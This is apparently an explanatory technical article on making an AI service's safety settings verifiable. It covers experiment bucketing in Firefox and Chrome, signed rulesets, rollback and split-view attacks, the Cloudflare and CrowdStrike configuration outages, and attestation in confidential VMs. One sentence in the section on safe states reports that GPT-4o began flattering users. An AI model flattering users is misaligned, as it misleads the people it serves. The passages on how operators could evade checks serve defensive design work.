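Firefox's experiments also arrive as signed settings. Normandy, a system for controlling Firefox remotely, has received its instructions, called recipes, this way since Firefox 68, according to Mozilla's *Remote Settings* documentation for the system. A newer system, Nimbus, assigns each user to one of 10,000 numbered buckets. A rollout to 5 per cent of users turns the flag on for buckets 0 to 499.

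To find a user's bucket, Mozilla hashes the user's identifier together with a name for the experiment. The automated tests published by Mozilla include a worked input, identifier 1234 and the name `test_namespace`:

1. The SHA-256 hash of the two values begins with `2a6e18a86edc`. Firefox keeps these 48 bits and discards the rest.
2. As an ordinary number, this is 46,652,348,460,764.
3. Dividing by 2⁴⁸, the number of possible 48-bit values, gives about 0.16574.
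4. Multiplying by 10,000 and dropping the fraction gives bucket 1,657.

The flag is off for this user at 5 per cent, because 1,657 is not below the cut-off of 500. It is still off at 10 per cent, where the cut-off is 1,000, and turns on at 20 per cent, where the cut-off is 2,000. Firefox's code compares the hash with the boundaries of the range instead of calculating the bucket number, but the result is practically the same.

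This method needs no stored list of participants, because the same identifier and experiment name always give the same bucket. Raising the cut-off adds users without removing any. A different experiment name reshuffles everyone, so the same people are not always first to get new features. If an experiment has several versions, Firefox uses a second hash to choose between them. Commercial tools work similarly. Optimizely's *How bucketing works* describes using a different hash function to map a user and an experiment to a number between 0 and 10,000, and notes that all Optimizely software gives the same result for the same inputs.

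An outsider can also test whether the share of users with a flag on fits the published rule. Among a million users, a 5 per cent rollout should reach about 50,000. The standard deviation is about 218 (the square root of 1,000,000 × 0.05 × 0.95), so the true figure should be within about 430 of 50,000 in 95 per cent of cases. If 8 per cent of randomly surveyed users had the flag on, either the survey was too small or the operator was not following the rule.

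### Signing the rule or signing each result

Suppose the invented AI service tests its looser filter on 5 per cent of users. It could sign the ruleset:

```
block_limit = 0.80 if bucket(user, "limit_test") < 500
              0.50 otherwise
```

User 1234 can calculate their bucket and work out which limit should apply, and an auditor can do the same for any identifier. The operator cannot apply the 0.80 limit to somebody in bucket 7,000 without breaking the rule or signing a different one. The signature commits the operator to this rule for all users, including those who have not signed up yet.

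Alternatively, the service could sign only the result for each user, such as "user 1234, limit 0.50". That signature proves that the operator issued this value, but not why. The operator could give 0.80 to everyone in one country, or to a single journalist, and every signature would still verify. If two users compared their results and found a difference, they couldn't tell whether it came from targeting or from an honest experiment.

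When Mozilla designed Normandy, it considered signing each response but rejected the idea, partly because its signing service could not handle so many requests and partly because short-lived signatures are harder to check. It signed each recipe separately instead, so the server could send only some of the recipes, and one bad signature did not disable the rest. Remote Settings signs the whole collection, so a missing recipe makes the check fail.

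Signing results lets the operator keep the rules private. A full ruleset can reveal unreleased features, and in an AI service it might show people how to avoid a safety filter. If the operator published the percentages and permitted values but kept the most sensitive text secret, outsiders could check who was in a test without knowing everything about what it did.

Even with a signed ruleset, the operator has some room to cheat because it chooses the experiment's name. If it knows a target's identifier, it can try names until the target falls into the first 500 buckets, which takes 20 attempts on average. Keeping ten known auditors out of the test as well raises the average only to about 33, since a random name works with probability 0.05 × 0.95¹⁰, or about 3 per cent. The final rule would look ordinary. The operator could not run this search if the user's device chose a random identifier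 and kept it private. Another defence would be to mix in a random number that nobody could predict when the operator chose the name.

### Old settings with valid signatures

The Update Framework (TUF) is an open-source design for delivering software updates safely even if an attacker controls the download server or has stolen some of the keys. Configuration bundles face several of the same attacks.

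Suppose the invented service's bundle with the 0.80 limit is number 7 and the one that restores 0.50 is number 8. A rollback attack returns a server from bundle 8 to bundle 7. In a freeze attack, as The Update Framework defines it, the attacker keeps sending files the client has already received, so a server on bundle 7 receives no sign that bundle 8 exists. A mix-and-match attack combines valid files that were never current together. If the operator keeps prompts and limits in separate bundles, an attacker could deliver a new, more permissive prompt with the old limit of 0.80, although engineers had approved that prompt only with 0.50.

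| Attack | What the AI server receives | Defence in TUF |
|---|---|---|
| Rollback | Bundle 7, after using bundle 8 | Refuse any version number lower than the highest one seen |
| Freeze | Bundle 7, long after bundle 8 came out | Require a recent signed statement of the current version |
| Mix-and-match | The new prompt with the old limit | Require a signed list of the versions that belong together |

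TUF divides signing among four main roles. The targets role signs the hashes of the files. The snapshot role signs the list of versions that belong together. The timestamp role signs a short statement of which snapshot is current, which expires quickly. The root role decides which keys the other three may use, and several people have to sign its decisions.

Separate keys limit the damage from a theft. The timestamp key signs so often that it has to be on a connected computer, which makes it the easiest to steal. A thief could use it to keep clients on old settings, but could not sign a new bundle that set the harm limit to 0.95. The operator can keep the targets key offline until someone approves a change.

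An attacker who steals the necessary signing keys could sign a bundle with a very high version number, and clients would then reject every genuine update as a rollback. The Update Framework lists this among the attacks that a design must withstand, so the operator needs a way to reset the version number after replacing a stolen key.

Expiring statements are also a burden because they have to be signed again regularly. Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?* calls these regular signatures heartbeats and describes them as by far the most controversial part of TUF, because they address a fairly narrow threat. If the signing system is down for longer than a statement lasts, clients have to stop or continue with settings that might be out of date. Maurer's advice at Facebook was to continue, which suits a website better than a safety filter. An AI service could keep the old values for most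 settings but switch to a strict harm limit once the statement expired. VMware gives test cases for a TUF client in which the stored statement has already expired. The client can still use an expired statement's version number to check what it has already seen.

Chrome and Firefox have some of these defences. Chrome's code compares a new seed's date with the stored seed's, but if the new one is older, Chromium only records this in its usage statistics and stores the seed anyway. Chrome does refuse to use expired seeds, according to Chromium. However, it records the time of each download as the fetch time, even if the seed is old. A limit counted from that time would catch a browser that had lost its connection, but not one that somebody kept supplying with the same old file.

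Firefox handles rollback better. It accepts a collection older than its own copy only if that copy is damaged and fails verification. It also normally loads the copy packaged with the browser if that has a newer timestamp than the stored one. Each new browser release therefore sets a minimum version for the collections it includes.

Mozilla's certificates loosely limit freeze attacks. Each is meant for 30 days of signing, and Mozilla adds 30 days before and after for computers with wrong clocks. On a computer with the right time, a signature therefore remains valid for between 30 and 60 days after Mozilla made it. This limit applies only when Firefox checks a signature. If the server reports the same timestamp that Firefox already has, Firefox normally treats its data as current and doesn't check the signature. An attacker who controlled that reply could probably hold Firefox on old settings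 for longer.

Mix-and-match attacks are less of a concern within Chrome's variations system, because Chrome gets all its studies in one signed file. Firefox signs and timestamps each collection separately, so it has the same protection within a collection but not between collections. An AI service should therefore put settings that depend on each other, such as a prompt and the filter tuned for it, in the same signed bundle.

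### Two users, two valid bundles

None of these defences stops the operator from creating a split view, because the operator holds all the keys. It can sign two versions of bundle 9, both with the right version number and a recent timestamp, and send them to different clients. TUF protects clients from people who attack the operator's delivery system, but not from the operator itself.

Users can find a split view by comparing configuration digests. This is fairly easy in Firefox because the browser applies the targeting rules after downloading a collection, and anyone can read a published collection at a public address, as Mozilla's *Getting Started* explains. But the server could recognise an auditor's connection and answer it differently. Chromium describes a public Google repository of seeds, but these are derived from the seeds Google serves, so users cannot expect their hashes to match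 that of the seed on disk.

If clients refuse any bundle that is not in a transparency log, the operator has to log both versions of bundle 9, and anyone who reads the log can see that two bundles have the same number. The operator's signatures are evidence that it issued both. A targeted user may still receive the second bundle before anybody notices, but the operator can no longer keep the split view secret.

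The log's operator could cheat too, by showing one version of the log to auditors and another to the targeted users. To prevent this, independent organisations called witnesses can check that each new version of the log only adds entries to the last one they saw, and then sign its root hash. Clients then accept only a version that enough witnesses have signed.

Readers also need each bundle's contents, because digests alone would not show that one bundle raised the harm limit. Logging an AI service's instructions is practical, since WhatsApp's Private Processing already logs a prompt in production. A logged bundle can still be bad, and companies have caused outages with files that were correctly authorised and delivered.

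### Flags on a server the user cannot inspect

A Chrome user's computer holds the seed, the program that checks it and the result, so the user can read the seed, recalculate the bucket and see whether the feature is on. When an AI company evaluates a flag on its own server, the user normally sees only the reply.

The server could check the signature on a bundle and then use a different limit. It could also follow the rule but enter the wrong country or a new user identifier. For users to check their assignment, each reply would have to include the configuration digest, the user facts the rule used, and the resulting values. Users could then recalculate their own buckets and confirm which limit should apply. They would still have to trust that the server compared the harm score with that limit.

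Remote attestation can fill that gap if the measured program contains the public key, the signature check and the code that evaluates the rules, and has no way to turn the checks off. Chromium has a command-line switch that accepts seeds without a signature for testing. The switch does little harm in a browser, where the user usually starts the program, but on an AI server someone who works for the operator starts it.

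The operator also controls the server's disk, and often its clock. A browser uses a file on the user's computer to record the newest version it has seen. If a server kept such a file, the operator could erase its record of bundle 8 by restoring an old copy of the whole disk. The operator could also set the clock back so that an expired statement looked current. The user's device therefore also has to record the highest version number it has seen and check the timestamp against its own clock.

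## Authorised configuration files that caused outages

A correctly signed file can still contain values that make no sense or that the receiving program cannot handle. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, had two large outages in late 2025 after sending bad settings to its own servers. In 2024 the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of computers in much the same way. Authorised staff or systems made all three changes, so signature checks like those in Chrome and Firefox would have passed every one.

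### A bot detector's file with too many rows

Cloudflare runs a machine learning model that scores each request for signs that it comes from a bot, and customers use the scores to decide which bots to block. The model depends on a feature file that lists the request traits the model should consider. A database query generates a new file every five minutes, and Cloudflare sends it to its whole network so that the model can keep up with new kinds of bot.

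At 11:05 UTC on 18 November 2025, engineers began giving database users explicit access to some underlying tables, so that they could control each user's queries more precisely. In its postmortem, Cloudflare (2025) printed the query that built the feature file:

```
SELECT name, type FROM system.columns
WHERE table = 'http_requests_features' order by name;
```

The query specifies a table but not a database. Until that morning, it had returned columns from only one database, `default`. With the new permissions, it also returned columns from the underlying tables in a second database, so the file listed features more than once.

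The model normally used about 60 features, and the program that ran it had reserved memory for at most 200. The new file exceeded that limit. (Cloudflare says the number of rows more than doubled, though 60 features would have to more than triple to exceed 200.) The program checked the limit but had no code for continuing after a failed check, so it stopped with an error, and visitors to customers' websites saw an error page.

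An older version of the program, which some customers still used, kept running but gave every request a score of zero. Customers who had told Cloudflare to block bots therefore turned away many real visitors. In the invented AI service, the same fault would instead let every reply reach the user without an error, because a harm score of zero is always below the limit.

The permission change reached the database cluster gradually, and the query produced a bad file only when it ran on an updated part. The network failed, recovered and failed again as good and bad files alternated. Cloudflare's status page, hosted elsewhere, also went down by coincidence, and staff suspected an attack. The gradual rollout did not protect the network, because each bad file went to every server at once.

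The first errors appeared at 11:20 or 11:28 (the postmortem gives both times), and an automated test detected them at 11:31. By 13:37 engineers were working to restore an earlier file. At 14:24 they stopped creating new files, then sent out a known good file and forced the program to restart. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, and the last services recovered at 17:06.

### The kill switch of 5 December

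Cloudflare was still changing how it distributed settings when the next outage came, less than three weeks later. Researchers had just disclosed a serious vulnerability in React, a popular framework for building websites. To protect customers, Cloudflare's firewall had to inspect larger requests, so engineers began using a gradual deployment system to raise the amount of each request it held in memory from 128 KB to 1 MB.

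During the rollout, the engineers noticed that an internal tool for testing firewall rules could not handle the larger size. Customers' traffic did not depend on the tool, so the engineers turned it off through the global configuration system, which sent changes to every server within seconds, with no gradual rollout.

The setting they changed was a kill switch for quickly disabling a faulty rule. Staff had used it in earlier incidents and followed the standard procedure this time, but they had never applied it to a rule that runs another set of rules. The older version of Cloudflare's program correctly skipped the rule, then looked for the results the rule would have produced and failed when it found none. According to Cloudflare (2025), this error had been in the code for many years.

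The change went out at 08:47 UTC and reached the whole network a minute later. Automated alerts led staff to declare an incident at 08:50, and traffic was back to normal at 09:12. The affected customers accounted for roughly 28 per cent of Cloudflare's HTTP traffic. Customers on the newer version of the program had no errors.

### CrowdStrike's twenty-first field

CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor monitors customers' computers for signs of attack. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that the company released the sensor's code in stages and let customers stay one or two versions behind. The files that specified which behaviour the sensor should look for had no staged rollout.

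In February 2024 CrowdStrike added a new type of detection rule. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that the rule type's definition listed 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values. Tests missed the mismatch because they used a wildcard, which matches anything, in the 21st field. The first rules that CrowdStrike sent to customers also used a wildcard there.

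At 04:09 UTC on 19 July, CrowdStrike released a file with a rule that required a particular value in the 21st field. A validator, the program that checks such files before release, had compared the rule with the definition and passed it. On customers' computers, the sensor looked for a 21st value in a list of 20 and read memory beyond the end of the list. Part of the sensor runs inside the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, so the whole computer crashed.

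CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that by then it had affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than one per cent of the total. ABC News' *Crowdstrike blames update for letting bad data slip through* reported that the outage grounded flights and disrupted banks and hospitals. Withdrawing the file protected computers that had not yet received it but did not repair the others. Microsoft published instructions for fixing those by hand. About 99 per cent of sensors were back online by 29 July.

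CrowdStrike puts each new version of its Windows sensor through Microsoft's certification tests with the rule files current at the time, so certification could not cover a file that CrowdStrike wrote later.

### Four controls and three outages

Operators have several ways to catch a file that is genuine but faulty. They would not have worked equally well in these cases.

| Control | Cloudflare, November | Cloudflare, December | CrowdStrike |
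|---|---|---|---|
| Size and format checks in the receiving program | Would have prevented the outage if the program had kept its old file | Little help, since the setting was valid | Would have prevented the crashes |
| Staged rollout | Would have limited the outage to the first servers | Would have limited the outage to the first servers | Would have limited the crashes to the first computers |
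| Automatic rollback | Would have saved up to three hours | Would have saved about 20 minutes | Little help once a computer had crashed |
| Testing the exact file | Would have revealed the fault | Would have revealed it on the older program | Would have revealed it in a real sensor |

A check has to compare the file with what the receiving program can handle. CrowdStrike's validator compared the file with an incorrect definition. The company has since made the sensor compare the number of values it has with the number the file requires, and now tests every new rule, not only the first of each type.

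A staged rollout would have helped in all three cases, even if nobody had foreseen the particular fault, but it needs a measurement that gets worse when something breaks. *Scaling with safety*, by Brahmbhatt, Deems and colleagues, describes Cloudflare's system for releasing software, which relies on performance data from its servers. Error counts would have exposed the crashes quickly, but might have missed the older program that scored every request as zero. The operator of the invented service would have to track the share of replies that the filter blocks at each stage of the rollout to notice the change from 0.50 to 0.80.

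Staging is also hard to use for files that change often. Cloudflare generates a new feature file every five minutes, so if one stage took ten minutes, as Facebook's canary test did, there would be two newer files before the first had passed. Cloudflare would have to test several at once or generate them less often. Human approval is even less practical, because someone would have to review 288 files a day. An automatic system would have to sign them, and it would have signed the bad ones too. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* argues that staged configuration makes little sense for smaller companies, because building it slows down their other work.

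### Cloudflare's repairs in 2026

In *Code Orange* (2025), a plan published two weeks after the second outage, Cloudflare admitted that it had treated software and settings very differently. New software went first to employees, then to free users and then to a growing share of other customers, and an anomaly at any stage could trigger an automatic rollback. Settings reached 90 per cent of servers within seconds. Cloudflare concluded that this speed was useful but rarely necessary, and promised to put settings through the same stages as software.

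Part of that work caused another outage on 20 February 2026, when an automated task meant to replace risky manual work began to delete customers' internet address blocks. The task's request included an option to select blocks awaiting deletion but left its value empty, so the server returned every block (Tuber and Trumic, 2026, *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*). The task worked through the list gradually, and an engineer stopped it after 50 minutes, when it had withdrawn about 1,100 of 4,306 blocks.

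Recovery took much longer, and the whole incident lasted just over six hours. Stopping the task did not bring back what it had deleted, and about 300 blocks had also lost the settings that linked them to Cloudflare's services. The company had no saved copy of the working state that it could quickly restore. It planned to create such copies and to automatically halt changes that happen too fast or too widely.

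Cloudflare announced on 1 May 2026 that the programme was complete (*Code Orange*, 2026). A new tool, Snapstone, packages settings changes, releases them in stages and reverses them automatically if server health declines. Teams can use it for data such as the feature file and for switches like the one that failed in December. Servers that receive an unreadable file now keep the last good one where possible. If there isn't one, the service either continues with reduced functions or stops, depending on what Cloudflare chose for it in advance.

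For bot detection, Cloudflare chose to let traffic through unscored because it considers that much better than downtime, though a safety filter should do the opposite. Cloudflare reported at least six outages of its own between June 2025 and February 2026, but its list of outage posts in late October 2026 showed none after February. Staged settings may not be the only reason for the drop.

### Emergency switches and pre-approved safe states

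All these safeguards delay emergency fixes. Suppose the invented service sends 1,000 replies a second, and one in 10,000 is a harmful reply that scores between 0.50 and 0.80. If the operator can restore the 0.50 limit in 15 seconds, the service will send one or two more of these harmful replies. If review, logging and a staged rollout take 40 minutes, it will send 240.

The usual answer is to do the slow work in advance. The operator prepares a small set of safe states, and reviewers approve, test and log them before anyone needs them. Bundle 8 of the invented service might contain these:

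```
normal:  block_limit = 0.50, tools on
strict:  block_limit = 0.30, tools off
closed:  refuse every request
```

In an emergency, an engineer on duty signs a short message that names one of these states and an expiry time. The servers accept the message with one signature because two people have already signed that state's contents. Returning to a looser state before the expiry time takes the normal two signatures. Somebody who stole the duty engineer's key could shut the service down but not weaken its filter.

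Putting the safe states inside the current bundle also avoids a conflict with rollback protection. Without them, servers would reject a return to bundle 7 even if it was the last one that worked, and the operator would have to sign the old settings again as bundle 9.

The switch must work when other systems have failed. In both of its 2025 outages, Cloudflare's own security systems kept staff from tools they needed, and some internal systems had gone down with the network. The company has since built backup access for 18 important services, and more than 200 employees practised using it in April 2026. A server that had to contact a transparency log before changing state could similarly get stuck if the log were unreachable. With pre-approved states, the server can store proof that the bundle is in the log, and the operator can log the activation afterwards. The activation message also needs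 its own route to the servers, because a halted configuration pipeline could block it. In one of Cloudflare's configuration systems, a failed change stops the pipeline by default, and Cloudflare notes that each halt blocks other changes.

Operators should test every safe state on every version of the program still in use, since Cloudflare's kill switch failed only on the older version. They also need to know how a temporary measure will end. After the November outage, Krebs on Security (2025) published questions for Cloudflare's customers about their own emergency changes, including who had approved them and whether anyone planned to undo them. Operators could answer both questions by logging who approved each change and giving it an expiry time.

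Safe states only help with problems somebody has anticipated. When GPT-4o began flattering users, OpenAI wrote a new prompt for that specific fault, which no earlier list would have contained. OpenAI also returned to the old model, but that took around a day, so a safe state has to be ready to run as well as approved. For an unexpected fault, the operator can switch to the strict or closed state while reviewers check a new bundle. A longer list of safe states would cover more emergencies, but users would know less about what to expect, because a verifier who accepts the bundle has to accept every state in it.

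## Fixing the settings when a confidential machine starts

A user's device can tell whether a confidential VM has loaded a configuration bundle only if the attestation report covers the bundle's digest, even if the operator has reviewed, signed and tested the bundle. Attestation reports from AMD and Intel processors both have a field that can hold this digest. The host (the machine and software that start the VM) fills in the field at launch, and nobody can change it until the VM stops. An operator who relies on the field therefore has to restart the VM to change a setting.

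### From a settings file to the hardware report

Confidential Containers is an open-source project that runs containers (programs packaged with the files they need) inside confidential VMs. It works with Kubernetes, a widely used system for running containers across many servers, but assumes that whoever controls Kubernetes or the host may be hostile. Each VM still needs some information from outside when it starts, such as the address of the server that will release its secrets. Building a separate system image for every such value would be impractical, so the project puts them in a file called initdata. Confidential Containers' *Init-Data* gives this layout:

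```
version = "0.1.0"
algorithm = "sha384"

[data]
"policy.rego" = '''...'''
"aa.toml"     = '''...'''
"cdh.toml"    = '''...'''
```

The policy file controls which Kubernetes requests the software in the VM accepts, and can, for example, allow only containers with certain hashes. The other two files hold settings for attestation and for fetching secrets. The *Initdata Specification* permits any named text, so the operator of the invented service could add a file containing `block_limit = 0.50`, as long as the service's program reads the limit from that file.

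The settings take effect, and the verifier checks them, as follows:

1. The deployer compresses the file and attaches it to the description of the pod, a group of containers that Kubernetes starts together.
2. The host hashes the file with the algorithm it names, and gives the hash to the processor when launching the VM.
3. The processor keeps the hash in the launch field and includes it in every attestation report from that VM.
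4. The host passes the file into the VM. Software there hashes the file again and compares the result with the field. If they differ, the pod fails to start.
5. The verifier checks the report's signature and compares the field with the hash it expects. A key server can withhold secrets until this check succeeds.

On AMD SEV-SNP, the field is a 32-byte value called HOST_DATA. Edgeless Systems' *AMD SEV-SNP attestation* explains that the host supplies the value in the command that completes the launch, and that AMD's security processor reports it without interpreting it. On Intel TDX, the field is a 48-byte value called MRCONFIGID. Intel (2025) lists it among the values the host sets when it initialises the VM, and suggests using it for the configuration of the operating system or runtime. Similar fields on other hardware range from 64 bytes on Arm CCA to 256 bytes on IBM's system.

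An untrusted host can fill in the field because it gains little by tampering. If it enters the expected hash but delivers a different file, the check inside the VM fails. If it enters the different file's hash, the VM starts, but the verifier receives an unexpected value and sends no prompt. The host can't remove the check inside the VM without changing the boot measurements.

By default, different workloads in Confidential Containers can have the same measured software. If two servers differed only in their harm limit, their measurements could differ only in the initdata hash.

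The hash protects the file from changes but does not keep it secret, because the host handles the file as plain text. The file should not contain passwords, or a system prompt that the cloud provider must not read.

The verifier also has to calculate the hash exactly as the host does. The hash field is 32 bytes long on AMD hardware and 48 bytes long on Intel hardware, so the host cuts the last 16 bytes off a SHA-384 hash on AMD and adds 16 zero bytes to a SHA-256 hash on Intel. Unlike Firefox's settings, initdata has no canonical form, so the same settings have different hashes when written in JSON and in TOML, another text format. Red Hat, a software company that sells a version of Confidential Containers, received a bug report about instructions that mixed SHA-256 with SHA-384 and caused initdata checks to fail. The mistake could have blocked correct settings, but it did not let in bad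 ones.

A matching hash is also of limited use if an administrator can open a command line inside the VM and edit the limit afterwards. Red Hat's product manual, in *Chapter 3. Configure*, warns against using the permissive default policy in production and tells customers to at least block the request that runs commands in a container. Since the policy is in the initdata file, the verifier can check that this block was in place from the start.

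### Two settings changes in one register

The launch field cannot record a change to a running VM. Intel TDX has four runtime measurement registers, RTMR0 to RTMR3, that can. They start at zero, and software inside the VM extends them by the same kind of rule as for boot measurements:

`new value = SHA-384(old value ‖ event digest)`

| Place in the report | Size | Who sets it | Changes after launch |
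|---|---|---|---|
| HOST_DATA (AMD SEV-SNP) | 32 bytes | Host | None |
| MRCONFIGID (Intel TDX) | 48 bytes | Host | None |
| RTMR0 to RTMR3 (Intel TDX) | 48 bytes each | Software inside the VM | Only by extension |

Suppose the example server starts on bundle 6, with a harm limit of 0.50. It later hot-reloads bundle 7, which raises the limit to 0.80, and then bundle 8, which restores it to 0.50. Just before loading each new bundle, the server extends a register with the bundle's digest.

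Real SHA-384 values have 96 hexadecimal digits, so this example uses a toy rule that multiplies the register's old value by 31, adds the event digest and keeps the last three digits. The register holds 412 after start-up, and the digests of bundles 7 and 8 are 275 and 638.

```
load bundle 7:  31 × 412 + 275 = 13,047  →  047
load bundle 8:  31 ×  47 + 638 =  2,095  →  095
```

The limit is back at 0.50, but the register has not returned to 412. The signed report contains only the final value, 095, so the server also sends an event log, a plain list of what it recorded. The verifier replays the log by applying the rule to each entry in turn and checks whether the result matches the register.

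| Changes listed in the log | Result of the replay | Matches 095? |
|---|---|---|
| Bundle 7, then bundle 8 | 095 | Yes |
| Bundle 8 only | 410 | No |
| Bundle 8, then bundle 7 | 985 | No |
| None | 412 | No |

The log needs no signature of its own, because omitting, adding or reordering any entry changes the result. With the toy rule, somebody could easily invent a false log that also ends at 095, but nobody knows a practical way to do this with SHA-384.

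Once the replay matches, the verifier can look up both bundles in a transparency log and learn that the server used a limit of 0.80 at some point. The verifier learns the order of the changes but not how long each bundle was in use, unless the server also recorded the times and had a reliable clock.

However, the register changes only when software in the VM extends it, because the processor does not detect new settings itself. The hypothetical server, as first described, gets its limit from the configuration service and records nothing, so the register would stay at 412 through both changes and an empty log would pass the replay. A buggy or malicious program could also record bundle 8 while loading bundle 7.

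The verifier therefore has to rely on someone who has read the measured program and confirmed that it records every setting before using it. One overlooked source of settings, such as the environment variables that WhatsApp's Private Processing loaded after measurement, is enough to defeat the scheme.

A report on a register also goes out of date. The server could load a new bundle a second after sending the report, and the user's device would not detect the change until it requested another. Prem, which sells access to AI models in confidential VMs, lets its client software reuse a successful check for 30 seconds. That is reasonable for settings fixed at launch if the requests keep going to the same VM, but it would be too long for settings that change while the VM runs, since a hot reload can take half that time.

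### Tinfoil's configuration file and dstack's compose file

Tinfoil, another company that runs AI models in confidential VMs, makes its settings part of the boot measurements. The settings file, `tinfoil-config.yml`, lists the model, the container images, the version of the VM image and the computing resources. Tinfoil publishes the file on GitHub and puts its SHA-256 hash in the kernel command line. During boot, the VM checks that the file on its disk matches this hash.

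For each release, an automated process on GitHub computes the VM's expected measurements and records them in Sigstore's transparency log. The user's client compares them with the attestation report before it sends a prompt. If Tinfoil changes one line of the file, the VM's measurements change, and clients will reject it until the new ones are in the log.

The configuration file also identifies the model's weights. The boot measurements can't cover the weights directly, because the VM loads them from disk afterwards. Tinfoil builds a tree of hashes over the weights and puts the top hash in the file, and the kernel checks every block of weights it reads against the tree. A matching measurement therefore also establishes which model the VM is running.

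Tinfoil is even stricter about its routing rules. Requests first reach a router in a separate confidential VM, and the router's program contains a fixed list of which GitHub repository each model must come from. Changing the list requires a new router release with new measurements. The router accepts a model server only if the server's measurements match the latest release in the repository listed for that model.

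A new configuration file for a model can take effect without any change to the router. A user who checks only the router knows which repository the model comes from, but not which release. To find out, the user can read the router's published list of the releases and servers it has accepted, and each reply includes the name of the server that produced it.

*Dstack* (Zhou, Wang and Yin, 2025) describes a framework for running AI models, AI agents or other programs in confidential VMs. The framework measures the operating system and the application's settings separately. The settings are in `app-compose.json`, which contains a Docker Compose file (a list of the containers to run and their options) and some metadata. The SHA-256 hash of `app-compose.json` is called the compose hash.

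The *TEE Attestation Guide for dstack Applications* says that registers RTMR0 to RTMR2 cover the virtual hardware, the kernel and the files needed to start the system. A verifier can calculate the expected values of these registers in advance from the published source code and the VM's processor count and memory size. RTMR3 contains the compose hash and other facts about the application. A reviewer can therefore approve the operating system once and then check only the settings when a developer changes them.

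RTMR3 has no single expected value. According to Phala's *How to Verify Your Application with MR-CONFIG-ID* (2026), a tutorial from the company behind dstack, the VM records ten events in RTMR3 while starting. One is the measurement of the key server the VM reached, which can differ each time the VM starts. The verifier has to replay all ten events before it can trust the compose hash in the log.

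Newer dstack images also use MRCONFIGID, so a verifier needs only one comparison. In the simpler of two formats, the field contains a version byte, the 32 bytes of the compose hash and 15 zero bytes. If the VM gets its keys from a key server, the field instead holds a single hash of the compose hash, the application's identifier and the key server's identity. Phala's formula for this hash uses Keccak-256, but its sample code calls SHA3-256, a closely related function that gives different results. A verifier built from the sample code would probably reject correctly configured machines.

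The compose hash covers a container's contents only if the compose file identifies the container by hash. Phala warns that a label such as `nginx:latest` can refer to different software from one day to the next, which would make the compose hash meaningless.

dstack also controls who may introduce a new version. A developer submits its hash to a smart contract, a program on a blockchain, and designated people approve it there. As Zhou and colleagues describe it, the key server then gives the application's keys only to VMs that run an approved version. The operator can still start an unapproved version, but that version can't decrypt the application's stored data. zkSecurity, which audited dstack, confirmed that the VM records the compose hash before it obtains these keys.

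The audit also notes that applications can extend RTMR3 while they run. An AI server could use this to record each bundle it hot-reloads, as in the example with bundles 7 and 8. The server could also add a second, false compose hash, so a verifier should accept only the hash recorded during start-up.

### Settings that the products leave out

Some products deliberately let the host choose certain settings. Anjuna's *Untrusted configuration* describes such a feature for AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's isolated environments for sensitive programs. The developer lists the environment variables the host may set, and can change their values without rebuilding the enclave. The host's values override those in the enclave's own configuration file, but values in a separate encrypted configuration take priority over both.

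Anjuna's examples of variables the host can set are the address of a log server and the logging level. It presents such variables as data that does not need to be trusted, which may be true for many programs. But on an AI server, the two together could let the host collect users' conversations, so Teaclave's rule would put both in the build. A verifier who reads the list can at least see which variables the host controls, but not their values.

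Contrast, a product from Edgeless Systems that also runs confidential containers, had less obvious gaps in its policy checks. According to the documentation for an older version, 1.6, the host could leave out environment variables or whole containers. Edgeless Systems also warned that the checks did not protect the contents of mounted ConfigMaps, the usual way to give settings to a program in Kubernetes. If the invented service had stored its limit in one, the host could have changed 0.50 to 0.80 without affecting the policy's hash.

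dstack's compose file can name environment variables without giving their values. The example in Phala's tutorial allows one called `API_KEY`. That is sensible for a password, which should not be in a file that others will inspect. But if a developer supplied the harm limit in this way, the compose hash would cover only its name.

Tinfoil lets customers attach encrypted disks that keep data between restarts. The attestation measurements don't cover these disks, and Tinfoil states that they have no protection against someone restoring an older copy. A program that read its harm limit from such a disk could return to 0.80 after a restart, even though nobody without the key could write a new value.

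Prem's attestation leaves out part of its routing. Its gateway checks the customer's account and chooses the service path for the requested model, while the prompt stays encrypted. Prem's client receives evidence about the confidential VM for that model and attaches the resulting session number to the request. According to Prem's documentation, attestation does not prove every detail of scheduling, load balancing or billing.

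This limitation matters for an AI service because the servers that received Anthropic's misrouted requests might all have passed attestation. Tinfoil's fixed list would catch a request sent to a server for the wrong model, but it would not catch poor load balancing among correct servers, because Tinfoil's ordinary backend still supplies the server addresses while the router runs.

### Restarting for every change

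Changing the initdata file does not require a new build, but the VM still has to restart. An AI server then has to check that its GPUs are in confidential mode and reload the model.

Suppose the invented service has 1,000 confidential VMs, each with a terabyte of weights on disks that deliver 5 GB a second. Loading the weights takes 200 seconds, and if the rest of the restart takes 100 seconds, each restart takes five minutes. To keep serving users, the operator restarts 50 VMs at a time, so changing a setting on all of them takes 20 rounds, or 100 minutes. The operator could make at most 14 such changes a day, one after another.

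That is very slow for an emergency. At the rate assumed earlier, the service would send about 300 more harmful replies while the operator restored the 0.50 limit, compared with one or two during a hot reload. Restarting every VM at once would stop the harmful replies immediately, but the service would be down for five minutes.

The slow restart does have one benefit, which is that it forces a staged rollout, beginning with the first 50 VMs.

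Each restart also lets the host attempt a rollback attack. The host can launch a VM with the old file for bundle 7 and the correct hash of that file, and the check inside the VM will succeed, so the verifier has to know that bundle 7 is out of date. Newer versions of TDX can report a version number for the configuration, but according to Intel the host sets this number too, so it could label an old file as new. A version number inside the file is safer because the hash covers it.

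An operator can avoid many restarts by putting more than the current values in the file. If the file contains a complete ruleset, the same VM can apply 0.50 to most users and 0.80 to a test group. If it also contains the strict and closed states, an engineer can switch running VMs to them, and the launch hash still covers everything the server may do. Only a change to the ruleset or to the list of states requires a restart.

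Some settings change so rarely that having to restart the machine to change them hardly matters. The logging level, the tools a model may use and the highest permitted harm limit would be good candidates for the launch file.

For settings that change more often, the operator could move the filter and the system prompt into a small VM in front of the large one, much as Tinfoil separates its router from its models. If the small VM restarted in 30 seconds, 20 rounds would take ten minutes, and the service would send about 30 of the harmful replies instead of 300. The large VMs would keep their weights in memory throughout. Every prompt and reply would have to pass through the small VM, which would have to attest the large VM before forwarding anything. An operator who needs changes to take effect within seconds has to send them to running machines, for example from an attested configuration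 server.

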